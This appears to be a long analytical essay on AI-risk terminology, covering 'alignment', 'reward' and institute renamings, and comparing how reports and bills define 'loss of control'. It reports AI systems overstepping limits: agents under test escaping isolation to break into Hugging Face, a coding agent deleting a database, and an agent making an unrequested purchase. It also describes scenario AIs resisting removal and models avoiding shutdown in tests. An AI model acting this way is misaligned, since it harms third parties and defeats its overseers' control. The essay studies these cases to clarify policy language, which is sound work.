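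Critch calls this a "conflationary alliance", a group that is larger than it would otherwise be because its members mean different things by the word they all support. The alliance grows as the word covers more concepts. It lasts only if something stops people from separating the meanings, because separating them would split the group into factions. Some members may deliberately keep the meanings blurred, but habit can have the same effect.

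Critch mentions "alignment" and "safety" as other words with mixed-up meanings but declines to debate them. "Alignment" would fit his theory only if people used it in different senses without realizing how much those senses differ, agreed on its importance partly because of that confusion, and resisted attempts to clarify it.

People use "alignment" in different senses. Roko distinguishes "aimability", making AI do what its owner or user intends, whether good or bad, from "goalcraft", choosing goals for AI that lead to the best outcomes. In informal Twitter polls, for which Roko gives no sample size, people were about evenly divided over which of these "alignment" means. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, similarly distinguishes "intent alignment" from "value alignment".

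In the 7 futures out of 100 in which a dictator uses AI to build a permanent regime, the AI may do what its user intends. Solving alignment in the first sense would not prevent those futures, and it might help the dictator.

According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, "alignment" originally referred to the problem of building AI that people could safely trust to act for them, at a time when many AI researchers thought it silly to talk about an AI's goals. Later, GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, could continue a list of fruit names translated into French, but it didn't follow instructions. Developers used alignment techniques to turn it into a convenient product, and researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want. But an AI can fail to do what we want just because it doesn't know how, which has nothing to do with its goals.

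The essay also criticizes developers for calling a model "aligned" when it only seems aligned to them, and argues that all these confusions make the situation look better than it is. Most of them do, but the ambiguity can also make it look worse. Someone who reads that nobody has solved alignment, in the sense of giving AI good values, may conclude that today's chatbots can't be trusted even with simple tasks such as translating a menu.

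It is harder to show that the ambiguity holds an alliance together. The best evidence may be Roko's account of an old mailing list, where Yudkowsky decided that people should not discuss what the world would be like after the singularity. He thought they would waste time arguing about politics before they had worked out how to control AI. If this account is right, it fits Critch's theory rather well, since people kept working together by setting aside a question that would have divided them. But there is also a more ordinary explanation, since a group may sensibly start with the most urgent problem.

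Specialists have not resisted clarification very hard since then either, and they still publish distinctions like Roko's. If Critch replied that inertia is enough to keep a confused word in use, any word that stayed confused would seem to confirm his theory. He himself says that a persistent alliance must "tautologically" resist having its meanings separated. One reader found the concept helpful but thought Critch had not argued especially well that such an alliance exists even for "consciousness".

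"AI safety" may be a better example. People who worry about extinction, biased hiring software or dangerous advice from chatbots can all support it. Some of those most worried about extinction have since stopped using the phrase. One objected that people often take it to mean that a safe but useless AI would count as success. Others have complained on LessWrong that "AI safety" now refers to a different group with a different political program, and one predicted that the same thing would happen to "AI pessimist" if it caught on. Critch would expect an alliance to break up this way once its members noticed that they meant different things. But the phrase may also have become too popular for its early users to control its meaning.

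### Technical words that suggest a conclusion

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to technical terms because of their associations, even when the terms are clearly defined. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), he quotes an old memo that criticizes programmers for naming a program's main loop something like "UNDERSTAND". Programmers who do this assume what they were supposed to demonstrate. The memo recommends calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer can still convince anyone that it understands something.

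Turner's list of suspect terms includes "agents", "optimal", "utility", "power-seeking" and "reward". In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behavior and adjust the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. They call the score "reward". Turner objects that the score changes the system, but the system probably won't pursue the score. Because "reward" sounds like something the system wants, people can easily assume that a system trained with it will try to get it, and that a sufficiently powerful one will seize control of whatever supplies it. Whether a system would pursue its score is a question about how training works, and the word can make that question seem settled. Turner estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to "word games" of this kind.

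Some readers replied that specialists who work with a term for long enough can detach it from its associations. One was quite sure that "expectation" meant a weighted average over a probability distribution, not the anticipation of a conscious mind. This reader suggested "policing arguments rather than language". If a misleading word leads someone to a wrong conclusion, a critic should be able to show the mistake by replacing the word with a neutral description.

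Turner and another reader disagreed about one such case, an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a trained AI might revolt to maximize its reward. Turner thought the argument relied heavily on the word "reward". The other reader answered that it would still stand if one wrote "thing that resulted in reinforcement" instead. If the other reader is right, they would have to settle their disagreement by studying how trained systems behave in new situations, not by changing the vocabulary.

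Detaching a word from its associations also takes effort. Another reader described keeping two meanings in mind, their own and their guess at the speaker's, and waiting to see whether either made the argument fail. The reader found this basically impossible when tired. Turner worries particularly about newcomers to the field, who have had less practice.

Turner makes a much bolder claim in the same post, that "a lot of the case for AI accident risk" comes down to subtle word games. As one reader pointed out, showing that terms are misleading is not much evidence for this, and Turner replied that he had not meant the essay to support it. He also says he has repeatedly talked to people whose mistakes matched the wording they used, but he judged what counted as a mistake. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording hardly changed the public's opinions, but this doesn't settle the matter,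 because Turner is concerned with researchers who build long arguments out of these terms.

### Which words gained ground

Counting words is a more systematic way to study a vocabulary than recalling conversations. For Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, the material was 424 articles from OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, along with the company's research publications. They grouped related words into 75 concepts and counted them by year. These are some of the counts for the website:

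| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

"Safety" and "risk" gained the most in raw counts, but raw counts rise whenever OpenAI publishes more text. Comparing words within the same year avoids this problem. For every 100 uses of "safe" and related words, uses of "alignment" fell from 89 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, and uses of "risk" rose from 16 in 2019 to 56 in 2024.

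Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary", but their counts don't show a decline, because "ethics" was never common on the company's website. The word did not appear there before 2019 and was used most in 2024. The article that used it most that year was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber had included it. Ethics comes up more often in OpenAI's research publications, 17.2% of which mention it in some form, compared with 3.8% of the website articles. Wilfley and colleagues think academic readers and outside co-authors may encourage the greater use in research.

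A word count can also combine different meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times on the website in 2017, more than in any other year, because it is also the reinforcement learning term for the rule a system uses to choose its actions. When the word became common again in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI was using it more for rules and regulation.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used software to label the situations described in each sentence about AI, such as a statement, a warning or a risk. The share of warnings tripled after the launch. Two annotators also classified 400 sentences about danger by hand. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences before the launch (35% and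 31% by the two annotators' counts) and about two thirds afterwards (64% and 67.5%). Broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled.

The title attributes this change to ChatGPT, but Ryazanov and colleagues say they have not established a cause. The second period they studied also includes the open letter calling for a pause in AI development and, on its next-to-last day, the statement on extinction. Some of the additional warnings may therefore be reports of people issuing warnings.

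Anthis and colleagues used much more text, with 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, starting in 2018. They used software to find groups of words that occur in similar contexts, rather than counting words chosen in advance. They labeled one of the Twitter groups "Existential Risk", and the five words closest to its center were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". People on Twitter apparently use these terms in similar contexts, even though "utopia" and "wipe out" describe very different outcomes.

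How often a word appears doesn't show how much it influences people. A columnist who mocks the idea of existential risk adds as much to the term's count as one who believes in it. Counts also don't record who read an article or changed their mind because of it. Frequent warnings may frighten readers, or editors may print more of them because readers are already frightened.

A message can also have an effect its author didn't want. Anthis and colleagues, who did not measure the effects of words either, suggest that people may shorten "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" to "Superintelligence is coming", which could encourage investors to build superintelligence sooner. Their example is Sam Altman, who has said that Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

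### Institutes that dropped "safety"

An institution can rename itself to change what people expect of it, as the Singularity Institute did when it dropped "singularity". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

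This separated two concerns that "AI safety" had covered, and it probably did not reassure critics who think catastrophic risks already distract from present harms. But Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change. If he was right, the government was correcting an impression of the institute more than giving it a new task. "Security" also suggests protection against hostile people, so it poorly describes the danger that an AI system might act against its own developers. The institute still worked on that danger, and in July 2025 it launched a funding program called the Alignment Project.

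In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the center would help American companies innovate. But he also told it to evaluate cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, much the same dangers as in the British announcement. Someone who knew only the new names would probably expect the two institutes to have less in common than they did.

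The United States and China chose different names for the same talks in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Washington said both sides had agreed to the term, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. But China's own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

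The difference might only reflect a preference for a familiar term. But it could matter if the governments disagree about what belongs on the agenda. "AI" covers chatbots, military drones and trade in chips, while "superintelligence" is much narrower, so the Chinese name would give either side more room to raise those other subjects. The next exchange is due by November 2026, and the topics officials discuss there will be better evidence of what the two governments agreed to than either name.

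## Loss of control: from a phrase to a legal category

"Loss of control" is officials' usual term for the danger that an AI system will escape the people running it. The phrase appears in an international scientific report, a European code of practice, a Californian law and two bills in the U.S. Congress, which differ on what it covers. The 2023 statement on extinction committed nobody to anything, but a company in California may have to report an accident to the state because it counts as a loss of control.

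People worried about losing control to machines before it became a legal category. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning, notes that Alan Turing mentioned the idea only once, in a piece published after his death. He cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which the machines never take control.

Other industries already used the phrase for more ordinary accidents. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for a definition to borrow from these industries, but found too many different ones to settle on one. In car safety, loss of control can mean that a car turns off the driver's intended path. In nuclear regulation, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a lost radioactive source. These meanings are little help in describing an AI system that might resist attempts to stop it.

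### The official definitions

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, defines "loss of control" differently in its 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 definition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, is that general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 definition, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

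The 2025 and 2026 wordings set different conditions. Suppose engineers could stop a group of AI systems only by shutting down every data center in the country for a month. The 2025 wording arguably excludes this case because the engineers have a clear path to regaining control, but the 2026 wording includes it because that path is extremely costly. Now suppose a simple fix exists but nobody has found it. The 2025 wording covers this case until someone does, but the 2026 wording may not.

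The 2025 edition also distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing. In the passive form, people stop exercising control, perhaps because they trust the system too much or because it makes decisions too quickly for them to check. The passive form doesn't require hostile AI and is similar to gradual disempowerment.

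The words "anyone's control" exclude some serious cases. If a criminal steals a model and runs it, the criminal controls it, so the case does not count, even though the developer has lost control. For the same reason, an AI that obeys a dictator does not count as loss of control under either edition, however much it harms other people.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by an international group of scientists, used nearly the same wording in 2025. Its definition refers to "advanced AI systems such as AGI" and to "human control", and also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. The newest edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control.

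The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code's definition, which covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code also lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking, which makes its definition the only official one here that names mechanisms. But the Code says only that the risks "may" emerge from these causes, so the list doesn't limit what the term covers. The list also doesn't mention people who simply stop supervising a system.

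California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses "loss of control" to describe one kind of "critical safety incident", which developers of the most powerful models must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A California State Assembly committee's analysis gives the wording as "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), quotes "foundation model", a broader category. The clause specifies how much harm is required but doesn't define loss of control. The law's duties on catastrophic risk also cover loss of control, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

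On the day California's governor signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for "adverse AI incidents", among them any "loss-of-control scenario". Such a scenario is one in which an AI system does at least one of seven things:

1. It acts against its instructions or programming.
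2. It breaks rules that its designers or operators set.
3. It changes rules or safety constraints without permission.
4. It goes beyond the scope they intended.
5. It pursues goals other than the ones they intended.
6. It subverts oversight or attempts to shut it down.
7. It is unpredictable in some other way that harms humanity.

The bill joins these items with "or", and only the seventh mentions harm. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator asked for no more than 100 has produced a loss-of-control scenario. A court might read the other items more narrowly because the last one mentions humanity, but the department would have to run its tests before any court had decided this. If the department counted every ignored instruction, it would probably find that every system it tested was almost certain to cause an adverse incident.

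A newer bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a list of critical safety incidents much like California's, but without the injury conditions. One item is "Loss of control of such model", which the bill does not define and which has no harm threshold. The bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" also includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

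| Text | Who loses control of what | Harm required | Can people regain control? | AI covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Everyone, of one or more AI systems | None stated | No clear path | General-purpose |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Everyone, of one or more AI systems | None stated | Only at extreme cost, or not at all | General-purpose |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Humans, of AI systems | None stated | No clear path | Advanced, "such as AGI" |
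| EU Code of Practice | Humans, of a model | None in the definition | Not addressed | General-purpose |
| SB 53 | Not stated, of a model | Death or bodily injury | Not addressed | Frontier models |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators, of a system | None for six of the seven behaviors | Not addressed | Any AI system |
| FRONTIER Act | Not stated, of a model | None stated | Not addressed | Frontier models |

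None of the seven requires superintelligence. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition sets no minimum ability, although the testing program would cover only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By contrast, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the Safety Report says such scenarios may occur if systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

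Unlike the four legal or regulatory definitions, the three scientific ones include whether people can regain control. A scientist may want to single out the worst futures, while a regulator usually needs to hear about a problem while it can still be fixed. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "loss of control" alone which purpose a writer has in mind.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* prefers the 2026 wording because it confines the term to catastrophic and existential risks, but the wording also covers some less serious cases. A program that copies itself so widely that nobody can ever delete it would meet the definition even if it were harmless, and the paper acknowledges that cases in which people can never regain control would vary in severity.

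An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". *Signals in the Noise* notes that a chatbot getting around one of its own safety restrictions is technically a loss-of-control event. It also describes a scale from 0 to 5 developed by the Institute for Security and Technology. On a scale, loss of control can be partial, whereas older writing on AI safety mostly treated control as something people either have or lack.

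### Twelve scenarios and three grades

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, also concluded that loss of control has degrees. They began with 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments and narrowed them down. First, they kept passages that gave a detailed story or argument for how an AI system could cause some outcome. Next, they kept scenarios that fitted the definition in the EU Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus, which left 40. Finally, they kept those specific enough for someone to estimate what the damage would cost, which left 12.

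Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two concern engineered pandemics, and two concern the disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of AI manipulating people.

The researchers wanted to rate each scenario on two qualities. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it would be to stop the harm from continuing, which includes stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set in motion. For example, switching off a system that has released a virus does not stop the virus. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both qualities, and converted it into a score:

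score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic and runs from 0, for an event that costs $1, to 100, for one that costs $550 trillion. Making an event ten times as expensive therefore adds only about 7 points. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion and scores 71. A $1 million accident scores 41, which looks rather close to human extinction on a graph.

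Stix and colleagues then divided the range into three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Approximate score | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below 62 | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | 62 to just under 100 | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | As severe and permanent as possible, such as extinction | About 100 | 4 |

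The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Its threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. Stix and colleagues adopted the higher figure for all types of damage, so if an AI system caused $500 million of damage to a power grid, the event would pass the government's threshold for such attacks but count as a Deviation under their definitions.

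One of their Bounded examples, "CyberChain Reaction", comes from another group's collection of scenarios. An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The 2025 Safety Report's definition might cover this case because there is no clear path to regaining control during the crisis, even though people eventually do regain it.

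### How far the numbers rest on judgement

For half of the 12 scenarios, Stix and colleagues found an existing cost estimate for the same or a very similar event. For the other half, they made their own rough calculations based on assumptions about where the event happens and how far it spreads. They assumed the United States when a scenario didn't name a place. The $550 trillion figure for extinction is also a judgement, and it comes to less than $70,000 for each of about 8 billion people.

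Even large errors would probably not change many grades. The cheapest scenario costs about 20 times the $1.4 billion threshold, so a Bounded scenario would become a Deviation only if its estimate were far too high. A bigger problem is that the researchers used a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence. Each scenario's two scores are therefore equal, and all 12 scenarios lie on one diagonal line across the graph.

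Their reason was that the scenarios give too little detail about how long the harm would last to price it separately. They argue that harms that are hard to stop tend to last longer and cost more, as long blackouts do, and that the two scores would be roughly equal for these 12 cases. That may be right, but the method can't distinguish a brief disaster from a small nuisance that nobody can stop. The self-copying program that no one can delete would be graded a Deviation if it cost little, although that grade is meant for events that are easy to contain.

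Since none of the 12 scenarios falls below the $1.4 billion line, the researchers also infer that "loss of control" does not apply to smaller events. In their view, this excludes everything that had happened by late 2025. Their examples of mere Deviations include a coding system that deleted a company's database against instructions and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

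This inference is weak. Writers who construct detailed scenarios usually choose something dramatic rather than something minor like an unwanted purchase. Most of the works also never use the phrase "loss of control", so they are poor evidence of how people use it. Stix and colleagues have a better argument about the EU Code, which classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", one with a significant impact on the European market. A deleted database at one company hardly meets that definition, even on a literal reading of "reliably direct".

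They also left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. This is the most awkward omission they could have made, because if AI systems took over and kept people healthy, comfortable and powerless, those people would have lost control and perhaps nothing else. Economists can estimate the cost of a blackout or a pandemic, but nobody knows what such a future would cost, or even whether output would fall. A method that includes only scenarios with a measurable cost therefore includes loss of control only when it leads to some other disaster.

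*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sets no exact boundaries between its grades, which Apollo Research's summary calls "approximate rather than numerically sharp". The grades are still useful as vocabulary. A legislator who writes "Bounded loss of control" excludes cases like the chatbot that exceeded its word limit by 20 words, and "Strict" means that there will be no recovery.

### What control is

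A more basic objection is that writers on loss of control rarely explain what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people may be trying to solve "an undefined problem". Most definitions describe an AI system escaping human control or oversight without defining "control". The objection is fair for most of the official texts, but less so for the EU Code, which roughly explains control by referring to the ability to direct, modify and shut down a model.

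The researchers define being in control as being able to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably, which they shorten to setting and getting goals. They think control over AI is the wrong thing to define, because people care about controlling machines mainly to protect food, shelter, friendships and other things that machines might put at risk. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook, they write, will still go hungry.

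The qualifications exclude goals that nobody can plausibly attain, such as travelling faster than light, or reliably attain, such as winning an honest lottery. They also exclude outcomes that happen whatever people do. Someone who wants the sun to rise gets that every day without controlling anything.

Chin and colleagues say that control has four requirements. A town council that wants clean drinking water can serve as an example:

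1. **Setting and resetting goals.** The council must be able to agree on a standard for the water, and to change it if scientists discover a new pollutant.
2. **A working control loop.** Somebody has to measure the water, decide what to do about the results and then do it, over and over again.
3. **Requisite variety.** This term from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, means having enough different responses to deal with whatever goes wrong. A waterworks that can only add chlorine can't deal with lead.
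4. **Goal alignment.** The people and systems doing the work must pursue goals that fit the council's. A contractor who earns more for every liter may prefer to keep dirty water flowing.

If any of these fails, the council loses some control over its water. AI could cause each kind of failure without being very capable. Staff who rely on an AI system for years may lose the skill to make decisions themselves, which damages the control loop. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine, which is a failure of variety. The judges have lost some control without any AI system gaining it, a possibility that is easy to miss if a definition focuses on whether a machine has escaped.

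The drawback of this definition is that it makes loss of control common and very old. Chin and colleagues accept this, writing that such scenarios "have existed for a long time". The waterworks with nothing but chlorine could lose control in a town with no computers. So could a government that misses its inflation target year after year, or a medieval village whose crops fail. One of their examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a customer a discount against company policy. Under this definition, the airline lost control in the same sense that humanity might lose control of its future.

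They answer that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A company can lose control of its discounts but keep control of its business, and an industry can collapse while humanity carries on. This restores the distinction between trivial and terrible cases, but mostly through the added words that specify who has lost control of what. For example, humanity losing the ability to feed itself would be just as alarming if nobody called it a loss of control.

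The definition also lets the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" depend on the people who set the goals and on their circumstances. An airline might accept one wrong discount in a thousand, while a nuclear plant could not accept that rate for a serious fault. This flexibility is sensible for a general theory, but a regulator would still have to choose a number.

The definition is harder to apply to a benevolent takeover. Suppose AI systems run the world and reliably give people whatever they ask for, except the power to replace those systems. People can still set and achieve most goals, so they seem to be largely in control, although the Safety Report would call this a loss of control if people had no way to regain it. Chin and colleagues say that their framework doesn't require people to control AI systems directly. Whether people have lost anything important then depends on whether they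 wanted to govern themselves, and the older definitions assume that they did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and moved to contain them. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

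Was this a loss of control? The table applies each definition to these facts:

| Definition | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | OpenAI had a way to regain control once it knew about the attack |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Probably not | Regaining control was possible and apparently not "extremely costly" |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | No | As for the 2025 Safety Report |
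| EU Code, read literally | Yes | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
| EU Code, as Stix and colleagues read it | Probably not | The attack would need a significant impact on the European market |
| SB 53 | No, unless it injured someone | The clause requires death or bodily injury |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents went beyond their intended scope, which is enough |
| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | The bill requires no injury but does not define the phrase |
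| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | No, if damage was below about $1.4 billion | It would be a Deviation |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for both companies | Neither achieved its goal of keeping the agents out of Hugging Face |

The answers differ even though the facts are the same in every row. One newspaper could report that OpenAI had lost control of its AI and another that it had not, and each could cite an official document. Neither answer shows how serious the attack was. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the answer is also "yes" for the chatbot that writes too much. Under SB 53, even if the answer is "no", the attack might still be a critical safety incident for another reason, such as the agents deceiving their developer.

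Whether an incident counts as loss of control can also depend on when the judgment is made. Until 20 July, OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents were responsible, so nobody there was trying to regain control. Someone applying the 2025 Safety Report's definition on 14 July might have said there was no clear path back, but would probably have changed their mind a week later. Whether a path is clear depends on what people know, which may be very little during an attack.

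Chin and colleagues would ask who lost control and at what level. OpenAI lost control of a test and Hugging Face lost control of its systems, but humanity didn't lose control of anything it needs to survive. This answer is more informative than a yes or no, although anyone could have given it without a new definition.

### A phrase that now sounds manageable

Some people who fear extinction have begun to find "loss of control" too mild. *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI*, a forum post about terminology, suggests that people increasingly use the phrase for problems with AI systems already on the market. It then sounds like losing control of a car, and if the driver can stop the skid, the author asks, "have you really lost control?" To the author, an AI system that steers a car into a ditch and one that removes all human influence over the future seem to need different names.

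This is one writer's impression, and the writer asks readers of the post whether they share it. But the legal texts make it plausible. If the Hawley-Blumenthal bill became law, officials would presumably publish annual figures on loss-of-control scenarios, most of which would be trivial. People who had seen those figures might well dismiss a warning that humanity could lose control of AI.

The author would let engineers keep "loss of control" for everyday failures and use "value lock-in" for the final disaster, in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future. This would change which futures are being described, as well as the tone. A human dictator who uses obedient AI to make a regime permanent has locked in a set of values without losing control of any machine. AI systems might also escape all human control and keep competing with one another for centuries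 with no values locked in, a possibility the author mentions. People who want a stronger word for an AI takeover would therefore need a different one.

### Governance misspecification

When legislators write a term into law, they use it as a stand-in for something they care about. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, calls it "governance misspecification" when the term does not match the law's purpose. The legislators may have misunderstood the technology from the start, or the technology may change later. Officials can then apply the law exactly as written and still fail to achieve its purpose.

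The review's clearest example is the United States' restriction of exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which was meant to keep computing power from its adversaries. The first threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second, which only unusually powerful machines reached at the time. But if speeds double every two years, a machine that ranks as high ten years later performs over 6 billion operations per second, and quite ordinary computers have passed the old limit.

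The government had to update the threshold six times within a decade. Even so, the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries, and they may have harmed national security by holding back American companies. The threshold was still precise, but it no longer identified the computers that the government was worried about.

A phrase can fail in the same way. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. The system complied with the treaty's wording but defeated much of its purpose.

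The American AI bills set a similar numerical threshold, 10²⁶ computing operations. Export officials had to keep raising their limit as computers got faster, but an AI threshold might need to come down, because developers may learn to train equally dangerous systems with less computing. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, officials would have to review the threshold at least every two years and take such advances into account, but they could only raise it. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution.

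Neither bill has a similar procedure for revising what "loss of control" means. Courts in many countries read undefined legal terms in their ordinary sense, as the review notes, and the ordinary sense of this phrase includes a skidding car. If judges read the FRONTIER Act that way, companies might have to treat every failure by an agent to follow instructions as a critical safety incident, and the serious incidents would be hard to find among the rest. As agents become more common, the number of such incidents would grow even if the agents became more reliable.

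Borrowing the Safety Report's definition would create the opposite problem. If an incident counted only when regaining control was impossible or extremely costly, a company would have nothing to report until it was too late for a report to help much. SB 53's condition of death or bodily injury is much easier to apply, but it measures harm instead of control, and whether anyone gets hurt may depend on luck. If hundreds of agents escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's computers, the developer's duty to report a loss of control might depend on whether the hospital had a working backup.

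## Tests for whether a new term adds content

Writers who find "loss of control" too vague or mild can coin another term. Some new terms help people notice something they had missed, but others only rename a familiar idea. Philosophers, political scientists and legal scholars have proposed criteria for telling the difference, mostly without AI catastrophe in mind. "AI-driven extinction" is a good test case for these criteria because it sounds more exact than "doom" and specifies both a cause and an outcome.

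### Carnap's explication and Gerring's trade-offs

In a 1950 book on probability, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a procedure that he called explication. Its task is "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one", in a sentence of his that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives his four requirements for the new concept:

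1. Exactness: it belongs to a language with clear rules, so people know how to use it.
2. Similarity: it keeps those uses of the old concept that matter for the purpose at hand.
3. Fruitfulness: it helps people state general laws, or connects the subject to theories that already work.
4. Simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other three requirements make necessary.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a concept can sacrifice some similarity to be more fruitful. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists no longer do. The biologists' concept of a fish fits older usage less well, but someone who knows that an animal is a fish in their sense can usually infer that it has gills and cold blood.

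Carnap also worked on the word "confirm". Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, and they may mean either of two things. If H is the hypothesis and E the evidence, these are

absolute confirmation: P(H given E) > some threshold, such as 90%

incremental confirmation: P(H given E) > P(H)

Suppose a model tries to avoid shutdown in a test, and this raises someone's probability of an AI takeover from 5% to 8%. The result confirms the takeover hypothesis incrementally, because it makes the hypothesis more probable, but not absolutely, because 8% is still low. A headline saying the test "confirms" fears of takeover would therefore be true only in the first sense. Carnap admitted that he had mixed up the two senses in parts of the book's first edition.

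Gerring (1999), in *What Makes a Concept Good?*, gives eight criteria for concepts in the social sciences. The table applies them to "doom":

| Criterion | Question | How "doom" does |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Do people already know the word in this sense? | Well |
| Resonance | Does it stick in the mind? | Very well |
| Parsimony | Are the term and its definition short? | The term is, but it has no agreed definition |
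| Coherence | Do the cases belong together? | Poorly, if they include both extinction and dictatorship |
| Differentiation | Can people tell it apart from similar concepts? | Poorly |
| Depth | Do the cases share other properties too? | Only a few |
| Theoretical utility | Does it help people draw wider conclusions? | Not much |
| Field utility | Does it fit in well among related terms? | Poorly, since it overlaps with most of them |

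"Doom" does best on the criteria that help a word spread and worst on those that help people reason with it, which may be why people still use it despite so much criticism. Gerring describes the criteria as a "tug of war" rather than as rules that a concept must pass. He says a writer can neglect any one of them, but only at some loss to the concept. For instance, "featherless biped" distinguishes humans from other species quite well but leaves out nearly everything people mean by "human".

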